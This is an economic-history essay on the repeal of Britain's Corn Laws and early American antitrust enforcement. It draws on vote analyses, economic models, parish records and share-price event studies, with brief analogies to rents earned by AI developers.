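Most studies of the vote use the American historian William Aydelotte's *British House of Commons Roll Call Data, 1841-1847*, which covers 186 votes and includes details of each member's background, constituency and business interests. Peplow corrected the data by checking which members were absent from the final Commons vote on repeal.

| Party | Against repeal | For repeal | Absent |
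|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 241 | 114 | 21 |
| Opposition | 10 | 235 | 34 |
| Total | 251 | 349 | 55 |

Weatherup gives the result as 327 to 229. Peplow's count has 22 more members on each side, perhaps because it includes pairs, members on opposite sides who agreed to stay away together. The majority is 98 in both counts, so the difference matters little. On Peplow's figures, the bill would have failed by 16 votes if all 114 of Peel's followers had stayed at home.

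Historians call these followers Peelites. After party, the best predictor of which Conservatives would join them was how they had voted in 1845 on Peel's proposal for a larger grant to Maynooth, a college in Ireland that trained Catholic priests. More than a million people signed petitions against the grant, and 159 Conservatives voted for it and 147 against. Peplow used a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the members into groups by whichever fact best predicts their votes, and the first split among Conservatives was the Maynooth vote. Most of those who had opposed the grant and sat for places with high attendance at Church of England services later opposed repeal. Among those who had supported the grant, wheat made a difference only in rural seats.

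Peplow's model classified about 80 percent of members correctly with the Maynooth vote and about 60 percent without it. But guessing that every Conservative would vote against repeal and every opposition member for it would have been right for 476 of the 655 members, or 73 percent, so the model's improvement over party alone is modest. It is also unclear whether the Maynooth vote measures religious feeling in the constituency, anger with Peel, or a member's willingness to follow him.

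### Measuring ideology from votes

Schonhardt-Bailey (2003), in *Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47*, tried to separate the influences of constituency interests, party and personal ideology on each member. She began with NOMINATE, a technique that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had devised for the US Congress. It represents each member, and the two possible outcomes of each vote, as points on a scale, and assumes that members usually choose the nearer outcome. A computer adjusts the points until they reproduce the actual votes as closely as possible, so two members who nearly always vote together end up close to each other.

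The score mixes the three influences, because a member may be at the protectionist end out of conviction or because his voters grow wheat. Schonhardt-Bailey therefore used a second step, from the economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan, which predicts each member's score from facts about his constituency and party and treats the remainder as ideology. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and Conservatives from wheat-growing counties typically score 70. One who scores 80 has a remainder of 10, which counts as his own conviction.

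She found that the Conservatives shared an ideology but represented two kinds of constituency. Those who stayed protectionist mostly represented farming districts, while the Peelites represented places that leaned more towards free trade. Before 1846 the Peelites still voted in line with general Conservative ideology, but in 1846 they abruptly began to vote as their constituents preferred. In her terms, they went from being trustees, who use their own judgement, to being delegates, who follow their voters' wishes.

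The method's weak point is the remainder, which includes everything the researcher did not measure. A member might score 80 because he was indebted to a protectionist patron, and the method would count this as ideology. The by-elections of 1846 also cast doubt on the idea that voters were pulling members towards free trade, since protectionists won two-thirds of them, although many of those seats may have been rural.

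### Wealth beyond land, and loyalty to Peel

Landowners' investments may explain why farming constituencies moved towards free trade. In her later book, *From the Corn Laws to Free Trade* (2006), Schonhardt-Bailey showed that landowners had been investing in railways, mining and industry in the decades before repeal. A landowner with railway shares lost some rent when grain became cheaper but could gain from the extra trade. She argued that landowners in many farming districts became neutral, or even mildly in favour of free trade, and that the Peelites tended to represent these districts. This would make these landowners a clear case of divided beneficiaries.

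McKeown (1989), in *The Politics of Corn Law Repeal and Theories of Commercial Policy*, had already doubted that this could be decisive. He looked at members' own holdings and argued that they could explain the result only if members had a very large amount of unrecorded business wealth. His test does not settle the matter, because Schonhardt-Bailey's argument also concerns the landowners in a member's district.

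McKeown found that members' votes were systematically related to their own economic interests and those of their constituents. But he attributed the change in the vote totals largely to the Peelites and to the Irish members who wanted to end the union with Britain. Neither group's economic circumstances had changed much in a few years. Irwin concludes from McKeown's work that personal allegiance to Peel was decisive for the Peelites.

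Allegiance can have material causes too. Conservatives who held government office backed the bill heavily, and McKeown noted that they stood to gain from patronage, meaning government jobs and favours for themselves, their families and their supporters. They also had more business interests than other Conservatives and represented places that grew less grain. A reply to McKeown, *‘The Politics of Corn Law Repeal’*, objects that ambition is a poor explanation, because everybody knew that Peel's plan might destroy the party, so a member who cared only about keeping his post had reason to worry.

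No statistical method can fully separate these motives, because the typical Peelite was likely to have business interests, a constituency that grew little grain and a reason to be grateful to Peel, all at once. When McKeown added party to his equations, the effect of belonging to the landed class almost disappeared and the effect of representing a grain-growing area reversed. Landowners from grain-growing areas were mostly Conservatives, so his equations could not separate the influence of landownership from that of party. Comparing the votes of 1844 and 1846 does narrow the possibilities, though. The constituencies barely changed in those two years, so their interests may explain which Conservatives switched, but not why they all switched in 1846.

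### Interests, ideas or fear

Stigler thought that individuals had hardly mattered, and that England would have moved towards free trade in grain as farming declined and manufacturing grew, even if Peel had been "a narrow, stupid man" and Cobden had spoken only Yiddish, with a stammer. The British economist Lionel Robbins disagreed, and thought it would be absurd to explain free trade without the influence of economists.

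Irwin's study of Peel only partly supports Robbins. Peel had read the economists for years and liked to point out how often they contradicted each other. In 1842 he defended protection, arguing that land bore special taxes, that home-grown grain was insurance against shortages abroad, and that sudden change would be unfair to people who had invested in farming. But in 1839 he had said that the Corn Laws could not last unless they were consistent with improving the condition of labourers.

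Many economists held that wages followed the price of food, so cheaper bread would soon lower pay and leave workers no better off. Peel treated the tariff cuts of 1842 as an experiment. He saw that wages did not fall when food became cheaper, and decided that the theory was wrong and the Corn Laws harmed workers. By early 1843 he was privately questioning whether he could go on defending the Corn Laws on principle. He told Prince Albert in late 1845 that he would have announced his change of mind before the next election if the Irish crisis had not come first.

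This suggests that the famine affected when Peel repealed the Corn Laws more than whether he did. A prime minister who still believed in protection could have suspended the duties for a few months and then restored them. However, Irwin relies mainly on Peel's own words, and Peel had broken his party's promise, so he had a strong reason to present his change of mind as an honest response to evidence. Trade might also have recovered after 1843 without the tariff cuts, in which case Peel's conclusion was right but the recovery was poor evidence for it.

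The political scientist Michael Lusztig (1995) argued that Peel repealed the Corn Laws to protect the constitution. According to Weatherup's summary, Peel thought the Reform Act had set a dangerous precedent by showing that outside pressure could move Parliament, and he gave up the Corn Laws as a "preemptive strike" against demands for wider democracy. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites give way. Schonhardt-Bailey's analysis of 587 speeches from 1846 offers some support for Lusztig's argument. Peel presented repeal as a way to preserve the landed character of Parliament, which allowed his followers to vote for it and still call themselves Conservatives. She found a similar motive in the House of Lords, where landowners could have blocked the bill.

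Boyer (2007), reviewing her book, was not convinced that Britain had been close to revolution. The Chartists, the working-class movement for the vote, wanted parliamentary reform and never formed an alliance with the League. They often disrupted its meetings, and some threw stones or fireworks at its lecturers. A few people tried to bring the two movements together, though. John Brooks, a Manchester manufacturer on the League's council, signed the Chartists' petition in 1842 and led a local union for complete suffrage. The unrest was also at its worst in 1842 and 1843, and Peel waited until the country was much calmer to repeal the Corn Laws.

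This objection to Lusztig's argument is weaker than it may seem, because a pre-emptive concession is supposed to come before the threat is serious. Cobden himself apparently thought that repeal had come too soon, and that another three or four years would have made the League strong enough to win many other reforms. But hardly any evidence could count against the argument, since both calm and unrest are consistent with it.

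Of these explanations, Peel's change of mind is the best supported for the timing of repeal, and the growth of industry is the most plausible reason why enough Conservatives followed him. Fear of democracy probably helped repeal pass the Lords.

The cotton manufacturers who funded the League owned the most advanced industry of their time. They were willing to spend large sums to end the Corn Laws, which protected landowners' rents, because they believed the laws raised their wage bills and lost them customers. With AI, the owners of the new industry would receive the rent themselves, so people who want to share it will have to find campaign money elsewhere.

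## Price models and parish records: what repeal cost landowners

Wheat prices rose just after repeal. British wheat cost 37 percent more in 1847 than in 1845, and imported wheat 70 percent more, probably because the potato famine had increased demand. Both prices collapsed after the commercial crisis of 1847, and by 1849 British wheat was 13 percent cheaper than in 1845. These prices don't measure what landowners lost, because the famine and the slump moved them at least as much as the end of the duty did. Economists have therefore either modelled the British economy with only the duty removed, or compared the places best suited to wheat with the rest of the country.

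### An economy of eighteen industries

*The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* starts from an input-output table for 1841, in which three historians recorded what each British industry bought from the others and what it sold to households and abroad. The food industry, for example, bought £36 million of British grain and £9 million of foreign grain. Irwin and Chepeliev split farming into grain, which made up 38 percent of farm output, and pastoral products such as wool, hay and milk, giving them eighteen industries in total. They divided the country's income between labour (65 percent), capital (25 percent) and land (10 percent).

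The model adds rules for how people respond to prices. Firms look for the cheapest way to produce, households buy more of what becomes cheaper, and workers and capital move to wherever they earn most. Landowners can turn wheat fields into pasture, though some fields suit the change better than others. A computer then finds the prices and wages at which every market balances, first with the duty and then without it. The two runs differ only in the duty, so the difference between their results is the effect of repeal. Economists call this kind of model a computable general equilibrium model. Its results depend on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Irwin and Chepeliev took some values for these responses from earlier research and assumed others, and ran the model with both weak and strong responses.

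Even the size of the duty has to be estimated, because it changed with the price of wheat under the sliding scale. It averaged 40 percent or more in the mid-1830s and about 10 percent between 1838 and 1842. Irwin and Chepeliev used 28 percent, the average over the decades before repeal. In 1990 the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson estimated that the Corn Laws had been equivalent to a 54 percent duty in the 1830s, and that Peel's tariff reform of 1842 removed 32 points of it, more than the 22 removed by repeal in 1846.

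### Why grain became only 4 to 5 percent cheaper

In the model, removing the 28 percent duty lowers the average price of grain in Britain by only 4 to 5 percent. When the duty ends, British buyers want more foreign grain, and growers in Poland, Germany and Denmark can supply much more only at a higher cost. The foreign price rises by 6 to 9 percent, so foreign growers receive part of what buyers used to pay in duty. Irwin and Chepeliev estimate that the price of imported grain in Britain therefore falls by about 20 percent.

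But imports made up only 10 to 15 percent of the grain Britain used. At 15 percent, a 20 percent fall in the price of imports lowers the average grain price by 3 percent. British grain becomes only about 1 percent cheaper, because the model treats British and foreign grain as similar but not identical, and many buyers keep buying the kind they know. Together these lower the average by nearly 4 percent, close to the model's result. Food prices fall by about 1 percent, since grain is only part of the cost of food.

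The assumption that buyers distinguish between British and foreign grain matters less than one might expect. When Irwin and Chepeliev made the two almost interchangeable, the price of British grain fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the average grain price still fell by only 5 to 6 percent because more buyers switched to imports and drove the foreign price up further.

### Who gained and who lost

In the model, the return to land falls by 3 to 4 percent, while wages and the return to capital rise by about 1 percent after adjusting for consumer prices. Grain output falls by 10 to 12 percent, and pastoral output grows by about 3 percent as landowners convert wheat fields to pasture.

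Land's small share of national income limited how much repeal could transfer. Landowners received £10 of every £100 of income in Britain as rent, so a 4 percent fall in rents would take 40 pence from them. Sharing that among everyone who received the other £90 would raise their incomes by less than half a percent. Workers and owners of capital gain more than that, partly because buyers no longer pay the duty on imported grain, and the Treasury loses that revenue.

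The richest tenth lose 1.4 percent and the other nine tenths gain 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The richest tenth received 89 percent of all rent from land but also 78 percent of the income from capital, so their gains as investors offset part of their losses as landlords. This fits Schonhardt-Bailey's account of landowners who had put money into railways and industry. The other nine tenths lived mainly on wages and spent about 70 percent of their budgets on food.

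In the model, repeal makes Britain as a whole 0.1 to 0.3 percent poorer, because the country pays more for foreign wheat and cotton and receives less for its textiles. Cotton textile output grows by less than 1 percent, although the manufacturers behind the Anti-Corn Law League had argued that the duties held back British industry.

The model predicts that grain output would fall by about 11 percent. Output fell by 13 percent between 1845 and 1849, but this exaggerates the fall because 1845 was a peak year. The model also predicts that wheat imports would grow by 67 percent, and they grew by between 91 and 168 percent, depending on the series.

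### Larger estimates from other models

Landowners lose much more in two earlier models, one by Williamson and one by O'Rourke. O'Rourke's *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (1997) measures how cheap grain affected rents and wages across Europe later in the century.

| Model | What changes | Rent on all land | Rent on grain land | Rent on pasture | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Chepeliev | Britain removes a 28 percent duty | Down 3 to 4 percent | – | – | Up 1 percent |
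| The same, with land fixed to one use | Britain removes a 28 percent duty | – | Down 12 to 13 percent | Up 4 percent | – |
| Williamson | Britain removes the Corn Laws | Down 12 percent | Down 41 percent | Up slightly | Up 12 percent for unskilled workers, 2 percent for skilled |
| O'Rourke | Grain prices fall by 29 percent | Down 9 percent | Down 38 percent | Up 14 percent | Up 3 to 6 percent |

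Irwin and Chepeliev attribute the difference mainly to land use. In the two earlier models, wheat land can't be switched to another use, so its owner bears the whole fall in the price of grain. When landowners can switch to cattle, the loss spreads over all farmland and is smaller for each owner. When Irwin and Chepeliev fixed land to one use in their own model, the loss on grain land rose to 12 or 13 percent.

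That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. Fixing land to one use also raises the rent on pasture, and if grain's share of rent matched its 38 percent share of farm output, the average loss would be only about 2 percent. Fixing land use therefore strongly affects which landowners lose, but it can't explain why Williamson and O'Rourke found a larger loss for landowners as a whole. O'Rourke modelled a much larger shock, a 29 percent fall in grain prices, compared with about 5 percent in Irwin and Chepeliev's model. Williamson's estimate of the gain to the whole economy assumed that Britain was too small to affect world prices, and Irwin and Chepeliev think his model's linear structure magnified the effects. O'Rourke's figures suggest that landowners could have lost little in 1846 and much more when prices fell further.

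### Comparing wheat parishes with the rest

Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, followed more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales from 1801 to 1901. Parishes were the smallest units of local government and averaged about 1,600 inhabitants. The wet, hilly west suits grass, while the drier, flatter east suits wheat. The researchers used United Nations data on soil and climate to rate each parish for wheat, and compared the better-suited half with the other half. They used suitability rather than the amount of wheat actually grown because farmers may have chosen their crops for reasons that also affected a parish's later growth, such as a nearby town.

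They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose a wheat parish and a grazing parish each had 1,000 people in 1841, and by 1901 the wheat parish has 1,230 and the grazing parish 1,500. Both went through the same sixty years of railways, falling death rates and new factories, so the grazing parish's growth is a guide to how much the wheat parish might have grown without the shock of cheap grain. The wheat parish is 18 percent smaller than the grazing parish, a gap we would miss if we saw only that its own population had grown.

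The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same pace if grain had not become cheaper. Nobody can test this directly, but Heblich and colleagues found that the groups had grown at the same pace before 1841. They also allowed for each parish's distance from London, Manchester, the nearest market town and the nearest coalfield. Farm machinery is an unlikely explanation for the decline of the wheat parishes, because machines that made grain cheaper to grow should have led farmers to plough more land. Instead, the area under cereals fell by 29 percent between 1871 and 1901, and permanent pasture grew by 35 percent.

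By 1901 the wheat parishes had lost 18 percent of their population relative to the others. Property there was worth 24 percent less by the same comparison in 1896, the last year with data. Labourers who owned no land shared the losses. Census records that Heblich and colleagues linked across decades show men leaving wheat districts more often than before, mostly for towns. Poor relief claims also rose there after repeal relative to other districts, though the gap narrowed late in the century, by which time many people had left.

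The figures of 18 and 24 percent probably overstate the absolute damage to the wheat parishes, because people who left often settled in the parishes used for comparison. If 100 people move from one parish of 1,000 to another of the same size, the first becomes 10 percent smaller than it was but 18 percent smaller than the second. Property values have the same problem, and they include houses, shops and factories as well as farmland, so part of the relative fall reflects buildings that nobody put up because people were leaving.

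### A small loss at first and a larger one after 1870

The gap in population between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance until 1871, 25 years after repeal. Rents kept rising after 1846, and British farming prospered in the middle of the century. Then the price of wheat fell much further. Ocean freight rates dropped by about 70 percent between 1840 and 1914, and railways connected the grain lands of the Midwest to the ports after the American Civil War ended in 1865. The Americas and Australia supplied 43 percent of Britain's wheat imports around 1871 and 95 percent by 1901. Relative to meat, wool and other pastoral products, wheat was on average 15 percent cheaper in 1846 to 1871 than in the three decades before, and a further 26 percent cheaper in 1871 to 1901.

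Repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 probably moved little income in its first years. Wheat landowners took their large loss a generation later, when steamships and railways brought prices down and Parliament did not restore the duties, though some other European governments raised theirs in response to the same cheap grain. Under the sliding scale of 1828, the British duty would have risen automatically as the price fell, keeping out the most American wheat when it was cheapest. Landowners mainly gave up protection against a fall in prices that hardly anyone in 1846 expected to be so large.

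Similarly, ending a policy that protects AI developers might change little while no rival can build a comparable model, but much more once cheaper technology lets rivals enter the market.

Some evidence suggests that the two periods differed less sharply than this. Heblich and colleagues also built a model of the whole country, in which the fall in grain prices makes workers about 2 percent better off in each period, 1846 to 1871 and 1871 to 1901. If workers gained nearly as much in the first period as in the second, repeal may have mattered sooner than the population figures suggest. But the first period covers 25 years, and some of its price fall came from transport, which was already becoming cheaper, rather than from repeal.

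In the same model, rents fall by up to 10 percent in the best wheat parishes and rise by up to 10 percent in the worst. Landlords in grazing country gain because workers move there and cattle farming becomes relatively more profitable. After adjusting for lower living costs, rents rise in most parishes. So the large losses after 1870 fell on the owners of wheat land, and many other landowners did well.

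Neither method can separate the effect of repeal from that of cheap transport in the later period, since that would require comparison with a Britain that kept the Corn Laws until 1901. Irwin and Chepeliev's model describes a single change in the economy of 1841, with no later fall in world prices. The parish comparison measures how wheat parishes fared relative to others, so it excludes any loss common to all parishes.

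The loss also cannot be traced to particular owners. In both models rents adjust fully to the new prices, so their estimates leave out the losses of tenants in the middle of a lease. Parish records give the value of property but not the owner's other wealth, such as railway shares.

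## Share prices: what investors expected from trust-busting

Historians have had to use models and parish records to estimate what repeal cost British landowners. The owners of American trusts held shares, whose prices change within hours of news about future profits. Share prices around 1900 therefore show what investors thought antitrust law would cost them, often years before a court ruled.

### Merging to stay within the law

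Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 but left judges and prosecutors to work out what counted as a restraint of trade. In the E. C. Knight case of 1895, the government challenged a sugar company that had bought its competitors and controlled 98 percent of the industry's capacity. The Supreme Court ruled that manufacturing was not commerce, so the federal government had no power over the merger. In 1897 and 1898 it ruled that the Act did forbid railway cartels, in which separate companies agree on prices. Companies therefore could not legally fix prices together, but they could apparently merge and charge the same prices. *The Stock Market and Early Antitrust Enforcement* (Bittlingmayer, 1993) notes that a group of pipe makers on trial for running a cartel merged before losing their final appeal.

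About 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations of competitors between 1896 and 1904, according to Lamoreaux's *The Problem of Bigness* (2019). She estimates conservatively that half of these combinations began with more than 40 percent of their markets, and a third with more than 70 percent.

William McKinley, who became president in 1897, filed only three antitrust suits, none of them against a manufacturer. Standard Oil had given $250,000 to help defeat his opponent. McKinley's attorneys general said that the Knight ruling prevented them from doing more, but Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2020), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, doubt it. The government had picked a weak case in Knight, because all the firms that the sugar company was buying were in one state, and it had not documented any restraint of trade. A better case might have succeeded. In 1900 the House of Representatives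 voted 274 to 1 for a drastic amendment to the Sherman Act, but the amendment never became law.

Non-enforcement was thus the protective policy behind the merged companies' rents. In September 1901 investors suddenly had reason to think it would end.

### How an event study works

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect the company to earn, so a change in price after unexpected news measures what they think the news is worth. But prices also move every day for other reasons, so an event study first estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose a railway's shares typically fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. If the market falls 5 percent on the day of the news and the railway's shares fall 8 percent, the market accounts for 6 points of the railway's fall. The remaining 2-point fall is the *abnormal return*, the part specific to the railway.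 Researchers then compare companies that the news should affect with similar ones that it shouldn't.

An abnormal return of minus 2 percent may mean that investors were sure the company would lose 2 percent of its value, or that they saw a one-in-ten chance of it losing 20 percent. The method also misses news that investors saw coming, because they had already sold.

### The shooting of McKinley

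Theodore Roosevelt had criticised the trusts as governor of New York. Insurance companies there wanted him out of the way, and the state's Republican boss helped make him McKinley's vice-president. On Friday 6 September 1901 an anarchist shot McKinley just as the stock market closed. Baker and colleagues studied four of the trading days that followed.

| Date | News | Average change in share prices | Further change for recently merged companies |
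|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | McKinley has been shot | Down 6.2 percent | Down 1.75 points |
| 9 September | Doctors expect McKinley to live | Up 3.3 percent | Up 1.97 points |
| 13 September | McKinley is close to death | Down 5.1 percent | Down 1.41 points |
| 16 September | Roosevelt, now president, promises to keep McKinley's policies | Up 4.9 percent | Up 1.97 points |

The last column compares the abnormal returns of 24 companies that had recently taken part in a merger with those of 24 that had not. Each group had 14 railways and 10 industrial companies.

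Any fear of unrest after the anarchist's attack, as opposed to fear of antitrust, should have lowered prices on 7 September, when investors learned of the shooting. But prices fell almost as much again on the 13th, when the main news was that Roosevelt was about to become president. Six other fatal or nearly fatal shootings of presidents lowered share prices by only 1.6 percent on average.

Roosevelt also differed from McKinley on tariffs and unions. The results barely changed when Baker and colleagues controlled for how much each company or its industry exported. They also found that the merged companies did not do noticeably worse in October 1902, when Roosevelt intervened in a coal strike without siding with the employers, but that estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. Companies whose merger plans had recently collapsed might gain if the government restrained their larger rivals,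 and their shares fell less than others on the bad days.

The evidence for a link with antitrust is therefore good, though it comes from only 48 companies. The extra losses were brief. Roosevelt kept McKinley's whole cabinet and promised to continue his policies "absolutely unbroken". The merged companies gained more on 16 September than they had lost on the 13th.

### The suit against Northern Securities

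In November 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan put two competing railways, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, under a holding company called Northern Securities, which existed to own shares in other companies. Northern Securities also owned the line that linked the two railways to Chicago. President Roosevelt's attorney general prepared a case against it in secret and announced it after the stock market closed on 19 February 1902. Morgan went to Washington and suggested to Roosevelt that their representatives settle the matter between them.

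By 1 March, shares in recently merged companies had lost 1.3 percent relative to others. The loss doubles if measured from a day or two before the announcement. Word may have spread early, because on 18 February Roosevelt had asked Senator Mark Hanna, a shareholder in Northern Securities, for his opinion of the merger. These figures exclude the merging railways because their ordinary shares weren't trading on the exchange. The losses fell on companies that the government had not sued in this case, but whose owners now thought it might.

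The Supreme Court ruled against Northern Securities by five votes to four in March 1904, and the Dow Jones index of industrial shares rose 2.6 percent that day, apparently because investors had feared something worse. Bittlingmayer points out that only four justices were prepared to ban all mergers between competitors. Two days later the attorney general said there would be no "running amuck" on trusts.

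Baker and colleagues also used company accounts from 1895 to 1905 to see whether profits fell as investors had expected. After 1900, the return on shareholders' money at the merged companies fell by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the other companies, a drop equal to nearly a fifth of the average return in 1900. Investment did not clearly fall.

This result is weaker than the one from share prices, because many companies published few figures and conditions changed in many ways after 1901. Lamoreaux found that most of the new combinations could not keep out competitors and lost customers to new firms whenever they raised prices. She cites a study that found 37 percent of 136 large mergers had failed completely by 1932. So the merged companies' profits might have fallen even if McKinley had lived.

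### The break-up of Standard Oil

The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. In *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, Burns (1977) found that the company's shares fell 6.5 percent that month after adjusting for market movements. They had already fallen 22 percent over the previous year while the market was flat, so the November figure probably captures only part of the effect. Baker and colleagues place Burns's work on dissolutions among the studies that found modest or negligible effects from antitrust. In their view, this is because most of these studies examined events investors had expected.

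On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court gave Standard Oil six months to split up, which produced 34 companies. The parent was a holding company, so it gave its shareholders its shares in the other companies, in proportion to their existing holdings. John D. Rockefeller, the founder, was worth about $300 million when the Court ruled and more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was praying for "another dissolution".

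It is unclear why Rockefeller's fortune tripled. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found that the main events of the case produced no statistically significant abnormal returns for Standard's shareholders, and concluded that investors expected the break-up to be ineffective. But in a 2025 article for the Cato Institute, the economist William Shughart, who co-wrote the paper, lists that explanation among several for which the 2004 study found no support. Another explanation on his list is that Standard had never published annual reports, so investors may have undervalued it until its parts began to trade publicly.

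A third explanation is the motor car. Petrol rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913, and Rockefeller would presumably have gained from that even if Standard had stayed whole. So his fortune is poor evidence of what the break-up did. Measuring its effect would require knowing what an undivided Standard would have been worth in 1913.

The break-up may have created some of the new wealth. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company, had developed a process that more than doubled the petrol obtainable from a barrel of crude oil. Managers at Standard's headquarters thought his plan to use it on a large scale was foolhardy, but the Indiana company went ahead once it was independent. It later licensed the patents to competitors, and both shareholders and drivers probably gained.

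Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, concludes that the breakup of Standard Oil had little effect on competition, and finds no discernible change in the industry's output or prices. New companies had already been taking business from Standard, helped by oil discoveries in Texas, Oklahoma and California. Its share of refining had fallen from as much as 90 percent to less than 70 percent by 1911, before the Court split it up.

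### Why the same owners can keep the rent

Many of the successor companies served different regions, so at first they competed for few customers. They also had the same owners. In the earlier example, a monopolist makes a product for £8 a unit and sells 600 units at £14, for a profit of £3,600. If a court splits the firm into two equal halves, each sells 300 units at £14 and earns £1,800. If one half then cuts its price to £13 and wins every customer, it sells 700 units and earns £3,500, while the other half earns nothing.

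| Investor | Income if both charge £14 | Income if one half cuts to £13 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 10 percent of the half that cuts its price | £180 | £350 |
| Owns 10 percent of both halves | £360 | £350 |

An investor who owns only one half of a broken-up company wants a price war, while an investor who owns both would rather the managers left prices alone. After the 1911 breakup, nearly all of Standard Oil's shareholders were in the second position. The halves don't need an illegal agreement to avoid competing, because neither has owners who want it to attack the other. This changes as shareholders sell their shares in one company and keep those in the other, or as managers start to care more about their own firm's growth than about its owners' other holdings.

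Similarly, if a court split an AI developer by giving its shareholders proportional stakes in each new company, the same investors could keep the rent unless the order also made each of them choose one company.

### Who wanted Standard prosecuted

Shughart argues that Standard's rivals drove the case for their own profit. Much of the public pressure came from articles by the journalist Ida Tarbell that began appearing in 1902. Her brother William was treasurer of Pure Oil, a competitor, and he gave her inside information and checked her drafts. William's boss was a leading witness before the federal commission whose inquiry preceded the lawsuit. Tarbell also believed that Rockefeller's railway tank cars had ruined her father, who made wooden oil barrels. An earlier article, *Tarring the Trust* (Reksulak and Shughart, 2012), traces the case to an alliance of rivals whose businesses Rockefeller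 had hurt by innovating.

But competitors with selfish motives may still have a valid complaint. Standard Oil's share of the industry rose from about 4 to 90 percent in the 1870s, and economists dispute whether it grew by being efficient. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, says there is now almost universal agreement that preferential railway rates were crucial. Shughart replies that railways often gave discounts to large shippers, who could fill whole trains, and that Rockefeller was a leading refiner before he received any.

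Lamoreaux sides with Klein. In 1871 and 1872 the railways planned to give selected refiners, including Standard, discounts on shipping their own oil and a payment for each shipment by their competitors. These payments are hard to explain as a reward for filling trains. Oil producers stopped the plan before it took effect, but while it still looked likely to go ahead, Rockefeller persuaded the other refiners in Cleveland to sell to him at prices they thought too low.

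Consumers played little part in the campaign. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, so they had little reason to complain. *The Letters of John Sherman and the Origins of Antitrust* (Troesken 2002) concludes that even Senator Sherman, after whom the Act is named, cared more about small, inefficient businesses than about consumers. As Olson's theory predicts, a few refiners organised and the millions of people who bought lamp oil did not. The organised challengers in the case were therefore mostly other business owners, who wanted some of Standard's customers and had no particular interest in passing on the rent to consumers.

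### Why trusts preferred federal law

The trusts may have welcomed a federal law. *Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws* (Schaller 2025) cites a 2000 study by Troesken, which found that trust share prices fell when states enforced their antitrust laws but rose after members of Congress proposed two federal ones. *Sherman's Missing "Supplement"* (Rauch 2020) describes the same study as showing that share prices fell much more in response to state laws and cases than to the Sherman Act. On either reading, investors expected state action to hurt the trusts more than federal action.

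Investors had some reason in 1890 to fear the states more than the federal government. States could revoke a company's charter, and in 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court made Standard Oil of Ohio leave the trust. But Standard reorganised as a holding company in New Jersey, which had relaxed its corporation law. Rauch counted 71 state prosecutions between 1889 and 1914 in the 19 states with the earliest antitrust rules, compared with 148 federal ones. His count misses some state cases because it depends on published court opinions. Schaller considers state enforcement strong for its time. Even so, the federal government, not the states, broke up Standard Oil.

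Federal antitrust enforcement was slow to begin because it had hardly any staff or money. Congress first funded it in 1903, and a year later the Department of Justice listed two professional staff responsible for it.

### Policing conduct rather than size

The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil for trying to exclude competitors, not for being large. In the same judgment, it set out the Rule of Reason, under which price-fixing agreements between separate companies were always illegal, but a single large company broke the law only if it had set out to exclude competitors. Lamoreaux argues that most people at the time wanted the law to work this way. They feared that trusts would crush smaller firms and corrupt politicians, but most policy makers did not want to punish a company that had grown by making something better or cheaper.

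This distinction was difficult to apply to actual companies such as the meatpackers. Gustavus Swift and a few competitors grew large in the 1880s by slaughtering cattle in the Midwest and sending the meat east in refrigerated railway cars, which made beef cheaper. Then they fixed prices. After the government obtained an injunction against this in 1902, the three largest packers set up a jointly owned company that adjusted its output to keep prices steady. In 1905 a federal agency, the Bureau of Corporations, largely cleared the industry because its prices and profits seemed reasonable. In 1912 a jury acquitted the directors of the joint company, but the owners announced the next day that they would dissolve it. Despite the acquittal, they had learned that deals with competitors invited prosecution.

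Under the Rule of Reason, courts attacked rents that companies had gained by shutting others out. They left alone most rents that came from technology, such as Swift's earnings from his refrigerated rail cars before the price-fixing began.

### The Panic of 1907 and the laws of 1913 and 1914

Bittlingmayer estimates that, between 1904 and 1914, the main share indexes fell 1 to 3 percent before each additional federal antitrust case in a month. News of cases often leaked months before the filing. Shares fell even in industries where the government sued nobody. Many businessmen blamed Roosevelt's suits for the sharp fall in share prices during 1907. In August he replied that "certain malefactors of great wealth" had provoked the trouble to discredit the government's policy. By late October, during a banking panic, the Dow had fallen 38 percent since January. One of Roosevelt's biographers attributes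 the year's financial troubles to excessive lending in several countries.

The panic made the government more lenient, at least briefly. Bankers pressed Roosevelt to ease off, and he let US Steel, the largest trust, buy a competitor, Tennessee Coal and Iron, because Morgan's associates said the purchase would calm the markets. Roosevelt had begun his antitrust campaign in 1902, when the economy was growing. This is evidence against the idea that rents fall only in a crisis.

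The purchase later helped split the Republicans. In October 1911 Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, sued to break up US Steel and cited the deal Roosevelt had approved. Roosevelt took this as a personal attack, and in 1912 he ran against Taft as the candidate of a new Progressive Party. The two men together won about half the vote, but the Democrat, Woodrow Wilson, won the presidency with 42 percent.

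Wilson's party also controlled both houses of Congress, and in two years it passed three important Acts. The first cut the tariff and taxed incomes.

| Law | What it did | Did it depend on the Republican split? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff Act, 1913 | Cut average duties on taxed imports from about 40 to about 27 percent | Largely, since most Republicans opposed it |
| Income tax, in the same Act | Taxed incomes above $3,000, at up to 7 percent | Partly: Congress had proposed the constitutional amendment in 1909, but Democrats set the rates |
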